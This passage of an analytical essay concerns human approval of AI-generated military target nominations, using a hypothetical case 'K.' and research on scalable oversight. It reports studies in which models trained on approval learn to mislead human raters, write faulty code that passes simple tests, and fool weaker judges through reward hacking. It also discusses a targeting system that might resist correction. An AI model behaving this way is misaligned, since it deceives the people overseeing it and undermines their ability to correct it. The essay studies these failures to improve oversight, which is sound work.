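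Wood and Rebera's case for human judgement is stronger when a person can see the mistake. In one of their examples, software flags an unarmed man as a threat, and an operator sees on video that he has no weapon. They think experienced people notice such things in ways no rule captures. But K.'s rank doesn't show on video, so even an approver with excellent judgement would need information from another source.

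Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares opaque systems with military dogs. A handler doesn't know what goes on in the dog's brain but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood wants the people who will handle an AI system to take part in its training, try to trick it, and help investigate its failures after it has been in use. They would be responsible for what it does and could halt a strike. He also separates trust in a system's capability and reliability from trust in its ethics. For example, a program might reliably find enemy vehicles but not account for civilians beside them.

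Trying to trick the system is good practice, because it shows staff where the program fails before an enemy does. Familiarity is a less reliable basis for trusting a fused nomination. A dog's handler sees within seconds that the dog has attacked the wrong person. Staff may never learn that the software was wrong about K., so they have little chance to learn to recognize such mistakes. Wood acknowledges that an AI system can spread one error across many weapons, and that false data or electronic interference can cause errors no dog would make. Wood and Rebera also note that developers may retrain a model within weeks, before anyone can fully review it. Staff might then be relying on instincts they formed with an older version.

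The approver is usually not the handler, so an approver who sees only the nomination has to trust the handler's instincts and again depends on the kind of chain Hardwig describes. Nathan Wood co-wrote both papers, so they don't count as independent support for each other. A command could test the papers' central claim by planting errors and checking whether staff who helped train the system catch more of them than staff who didn't.

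### Where the positions agree and differ

These positions start from different ideas of justification, but none of them supports relying on K.'s 93%.

| Position | What reliance needs | What is wrong in K.'s case |
|---|---|---|
| Hardwig | Someone in the chain has the evidence | The analyst's evidence supports only "may be a commander" |
| Goldman | Signs that the source is competent and honest | The three reports that agree are copies |
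| Durán and Formanek | A process that is reliable for such cases | Similar cases are usually wrong |
| Enoch, Spectre and Fisher | Evidence that would differ if the claim were false | Two of the reports would have been the same |
| Wood and Rebera | No better option, and limits on use | Staff had nine weeks to check |
| Wood | A handler who knows how the system fails | Nobody can learn this without finding out K.'s rank |

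In practice, they all require someone, not necessarily the approver, to have good evidence about the source that covers the kind of claim in question. They also let the approver refuse when there is a specific reason for doubt, such as the informant's report.

The disagreements would matter more if K.'s three reports really were independent, no informant had contradicted them, and the software had a proven record with such cases. Durán and Formanek's view would then justify believing the 93%, even if no one understood the software. Someone who took the rodeo puzzle seriously would first ask whether the reports were about K. himself or only about men like him. Wood and Rebera would still prefer a person or a simpler program to do the work if either had time. Whether 93% was enough to act on would depend on who else was in the house and what K. was likely to do if the approver waited.

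## Methods from AI research for overseeing outputs people cannot verify

AI developers also have to decide whether to accept work that nobody on their staff could have produced, such as a proof or a long program written by a model. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the goal as letting an overseer with limited resources evaluate a more capable system whose reasoning the overseer can't repeat.

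The approver of K.'s nomination is in a similar position, because one system argues for one answer and one person accepts or rejects it. Oversight researchers call this arrangement consultancy and mostly use it as a baseline that better methods should beat. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

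The methods below are still largely experimental. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### What training on approval can teach a model

Developers often train language models on human ratings. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the model may learn to give convincing answers whether or not they are right.

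Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to spot wrong answers to questions about long stories and faulty solutions to programming problems. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training made the models' output more persuasive but hardly more accurate. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. For programs, the rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models had learned to pick or invent supporting quotations, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tend to run.

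These numbers are probably too high. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted the ratings was not given the stories, so it could reward answers only for how they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

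The bug is relevant to targeting because approvers often see only a summary. If a developer trained nomination software on past approval decisions, it might learn that approvers accept "three sources" more readily than "one call, reported three times". It is unclear whether anyone trains targeting software this way.

### Non-experts supervising a model

To test an oversight method, researchers need questions that are too hard for the overseer but that someone else can mark. In a common design, people without expertise answer such questions with a model's help, and researchers compare their answers with experts' answers. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a model did better than either people or the model alone.

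Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The earlier result may have a less impressive explanation, which is that participants simply answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy raises the score without helping anyone detect the model's mistakes, and it becomes less useful as models learn what people know.

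Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. The arguments did not improve people's accuracy overall, but they helped on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, people searched the internet to check the model's answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

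An approver who knows that the software is usually right is in the same situation. Half an hour of searching may only make the approver more confident of K.'s rank, particularly if the search finds more copies of the same report. Reading the best argument that K. is a driver should help more, because the approver will then know what to look for.

### Breaking a judgement into parts

Task decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones, and a person or a model then combines the answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts. The model answered the parts for which its confidence was high, people without special expertise answered most of the rest, and the model combined the answers.

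| Task | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Questions about long texts | +25 points |
| Very hard academic questions | +18 points |
| Factual questions that need a web search | +10 points |
| Detecting deception | None |
| Graduate-level science | −41.7 points |

Xu and colleagues collected these answers on only 191 questions from eight datasets, so each figure rests on a few dozen questions at most. But the method clearly failed on deception because the subtasks left out the original question. When asked whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening, and nobody had to judge the AI's behavior.

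Software could split K.'s nomination just as badly. The answer to both "Was the call on 3 March?" and "Does the database list K. as a commander?" is yes, but neither question would lead a reviewer to ask who was speaking. The four links used earlier to check device attribution are a better way to split it because they follow the inference rather than the contents of the file. People should therefore write the list of parts in advance for each type of target.

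*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that even after a task is split, a subtask may still be a judgement on which experts disagree. K.'s rank is an example. According to the paper, decomposition is still useful if each part is easier than the whole. For tasks that don't split easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a different division, in which each specialist only rules out answers in their own field. An expert on Iranian schools who knows nothing about naval bases might still recognise that the building in Minab was not a naval base.

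### AI critics

A critic is a model that looks for mistakes in another model's output and describes them to a judge. In 2024 a critic called CriticGPT outperformed individual people at finding faults in computer code, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Critics also report faults that do not exist.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer, a copy of it acting as critic agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model decided whether the answer was right. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, but made no difference in the other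 two. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

Pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings that failed, the judges did much less of their own checking after seeing the critic's opinion, and treated that opinion as testimony. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule, and their judges were all AI models. But a human approver who sees that the critic has no objection could easily stop checking too.

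A critic may also become too lenient after reviewing several drafts of the same work. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system that attempts open mathematical problems, a critic that had reviewed one solution through its drafts accepted incomplete versions seven times. A fresh copy that had not seen the earlier discussion rejected all of them. On another problem, a critic accepted a wrong proof that relied on a claim missing from the cited papers, and on a third, it repeatedly rejected a solution that human referees judged nearly correct.

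Outside mathematics and code, AI critics are less dependable. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a 2025 test on 91 errors that researchers had confirmed in their own scientific papers. No model found more than 21.1% of them, and for each model, at most 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the 91. In a newer comparison on 82 papers, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review, but its individual criticisms were correct less often than people's.

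The judge's accuracy also depends on how much of the critic's work the judge sees. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked AI-written sentences with help from a second AI that searched the web. The study focused on 280 sentences that the second AI was unsure about. People judged 69.3% of these correctly without help and 73.3% with the search results and selected quotations. Adding the second AI's reasoning and verdict removed the improvement, because people then followed that AI when it was wrong.

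When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more practised participants, the quotations no longer helped, and showing them the full output with the AI's confidence made them less accurate. Trained target reviewers may resemble this group more than the first. A command should therefore test a critic on its own staff, then retest it after they have used it for some months.

### Debate between models

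In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 in the hope that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. In studies before 2025, it mostly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and results were mixed when the judge had the same information.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, offer the best evidence so far that debate can help people without such a hidden text. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics and wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about many aspects of each. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the statements, taking three turns of at most 100 words.

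| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, right or wrong | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote among several people | 43.1% | 62.5% |

The gains from debate and from voting are unlikely to be due to chance. But people who read a debate still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The debate group also started lower than the group with one adviser, which left it more room to improve. Discussion after the debate brought no further gain, so a targeting board might do better to collect its members' votes before they talk.

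AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. These mixed results are a reason to be cautious about replacing the human judge with a model when there are too many nominations for people to read.

In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who saw an AI argue both sides did no better than people without help, and worse than those who saw only the quotations. The people who saw the debate could also search the web, so the debate may have given them little new information.

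Debate can also reduce the problem of training on approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its rewards rose. With a critic rewarded for persuading the judge, accuracy peaked about two points higher and held up for longer. The critic could write at most 150 words. In early runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right.

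*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that even honest models can mislead a judge by how they frame true evidence. For instance, a debater could stress K.'s weekly calls to a known commander without mentioning that a driver might make the same calls.

### When the checker shares the error

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to choose the same wrong answers, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), errors become more alike as models become more capable. Using a different type of model as the second one may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge, and the language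 models repeated nearly all of its confident errors.

Mixing models can still be worthwhile. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate. Panels of different models improved from 58% to 64% during the discussion, while panels of identical models fell from 51% to 48%, a decline that could be due to chance.

The judges in those experiments all had the same information. In targeting, the nominator and the critic may also share a false record, which choosing a different model cannot correct. In an invented example, software nominates 1,000 buildings using a database, and 100 of them have changed use since their records were last updated. A command then tries four critics.

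| What the critic reads | Wrong nominations caught | Correct ones flagged | Wrong among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same record | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 10% |
| The same record, with another developer's model | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 10% |
| The record and a seven-year-old image | 20 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 8.6% |
| The record and a fresh image | 70 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 3.4% |

The first two critics agree with every nomination because the record describes a military building, so their agreement is not evidence that a nomination is correct. As with the reported alerts before the Minab strike, a warning about age wouldn't single out the 100 wrong ones if every record were old. The third critic catches buildings that had already changed by the date of the older picture.

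The fourth critic flags 115 buildings for a person to examine, and 70 of those have changed. It still passes 30 other buildings that have changed, perhaps because the change isn't visible from outside, as when a clinic moves into an office. It would probably do better if it described the image before reading the database label, since a critic that has already read "barracks" may mistake a playground for a parade ground.

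In this example, the critic catches errors mainly because it has a fresh image. A person with the same image might catch as many, though more slowly. For K., a critic that rereads the translated call would repeat any mistake in the translation. One that goes back to the recording may not, but neither critic would know who else uses the phone.

### Where the comparison with targeting fails

In each experiment above, the researchers already know the answer. The judge lacks skill, time or access to a text, and a good debater or critic can make up for that. In K.'s case, the decisive fact may be that his brother was holding the phone on 3 March. No database contains that fact, so two models could not discover it by debating the call. A debate might still reveal that nobody has identified the speaker, which would be a good reason to send someone to ask.

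Most experiments also offer two answers, one of which is right, but K. might be a commander, a driver or a commander's brother. If one model argues for "commander" and the other for "driver", the approver may pick the more convincing answer even when both are wrong.

Enemy deception is a different problem from a dishonest model. When a debater invents a quotation from a story, anyone who opens the story can catch it. But if K. has given his phone to a cousin, both debaters can report the location data accurately and still mislead the approver. Sahoo makes one of the few explicit connections between scalable oversight and military AI, arguing that control fails when a system's own assessment outweighs the operator's authority and the operator can't evaluate its reasoning in time. He proposes sending the system small, harmless corrections, disguised as routine commands, to see whether it still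 obeys. This could expose a system that resists correction, but a system that obeys can still rely on false data.

A command also cannot rely on the software's confidence to judge when deception is likely. In Xu and colleagues' tests on deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Secrecy also limits what a critic can argue. Elasky and colleagues' method works only if the judge checks the critic's claims, and an approver can't check an objection that comes from a report he or she isn't allowed to read. In a debate, the model arguing that K. is a driver might have to leave out its best evidence, the informant, and the approver would then compare only what each side was allowed to disclose.

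Finally, a command needs to know how often its checks fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* offers guarantees for a person who checks a model's claims, but they depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check wrong. Suppose these rates are at most 20% and 10%. A false claim then survives one check at most 30% of the time, and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. A command could measure both rates for buildings by visiting some of them, but it would often have to guess the rates for men's roles. The 2.7% limit also wouldn't apply if all three checks relied on the same call.

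### What could help an approver, and how to test it

A critic with its own source of evidence looks most promising, especially for fixed buildings, where people can often get fresh images and later establish the truth. The experiments suggest that the critic should start without seeing the nominator's reasoning, give one short critique, and show the approver the image before any verdict. A fixed list of questions takes few resources and would suit claims about people better, provided that "nobody knows" is an acceptable answer.

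Debate seems more useful for planned targets whose evidence is disputed. The debates Carro and colleagues used have up to 600 words, which take about three minutes to read. At that length, reading the debates for 1,000 nominations would take 50 hours, not counting time to check the claims. That is a quarter of the time the 20 reviewers in the earlier example had in a day.

A command could compare these methods in a trial using old nominations of buildings whose use on a given date has since been confirmed. It would randomly assign each approver to one of these groups.

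| Group | What approvers see besides the usual summary |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | A recent image |
| 3 | The verdict of a critic that read the same record |
| 4 | A recent image, with changes marked by a critic |
| 5 | The same marked image, with the critic's verdict and reasoning |
| 6 | A debate between two models that have the recent image |

If group 4 does no better than group 2, the image helped and the critic did not. If group 3 approves more wrong nominations than group 1, the critic's agreement gives approvers false confidence. Comparing groups 4 and 5 would show whether the verdict makes trained staff follow the critic's mistakes, as it did in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

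The command would probably have to add some planted errors to the real ones, and the planted errors would need checking too. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a way to check planted flaws in the designs of AI experiments. Reviewers see the original and altered versions side by side and choose the sounder one before learning what the flaw was. They then judge whether the flaw was fair and serious. Former targeting staff could check altered nominations the same way.

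In some cases, none of the material should contain the answer, so the right response is to refuse or ask for more. In others, the recent image should itself be deceptive. These cases would test whether the methods still work where targeting differs most from the published experiments.

The trial would have to record how many wrong nominations each group approved, how many correct ones it rejected, and how long it took. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong approvals from 70% to 50%, each group would need about 93 independent decisions on wrong nominations. It would need more if each approver judged many cases, because one person's mistakes tend to be alike.
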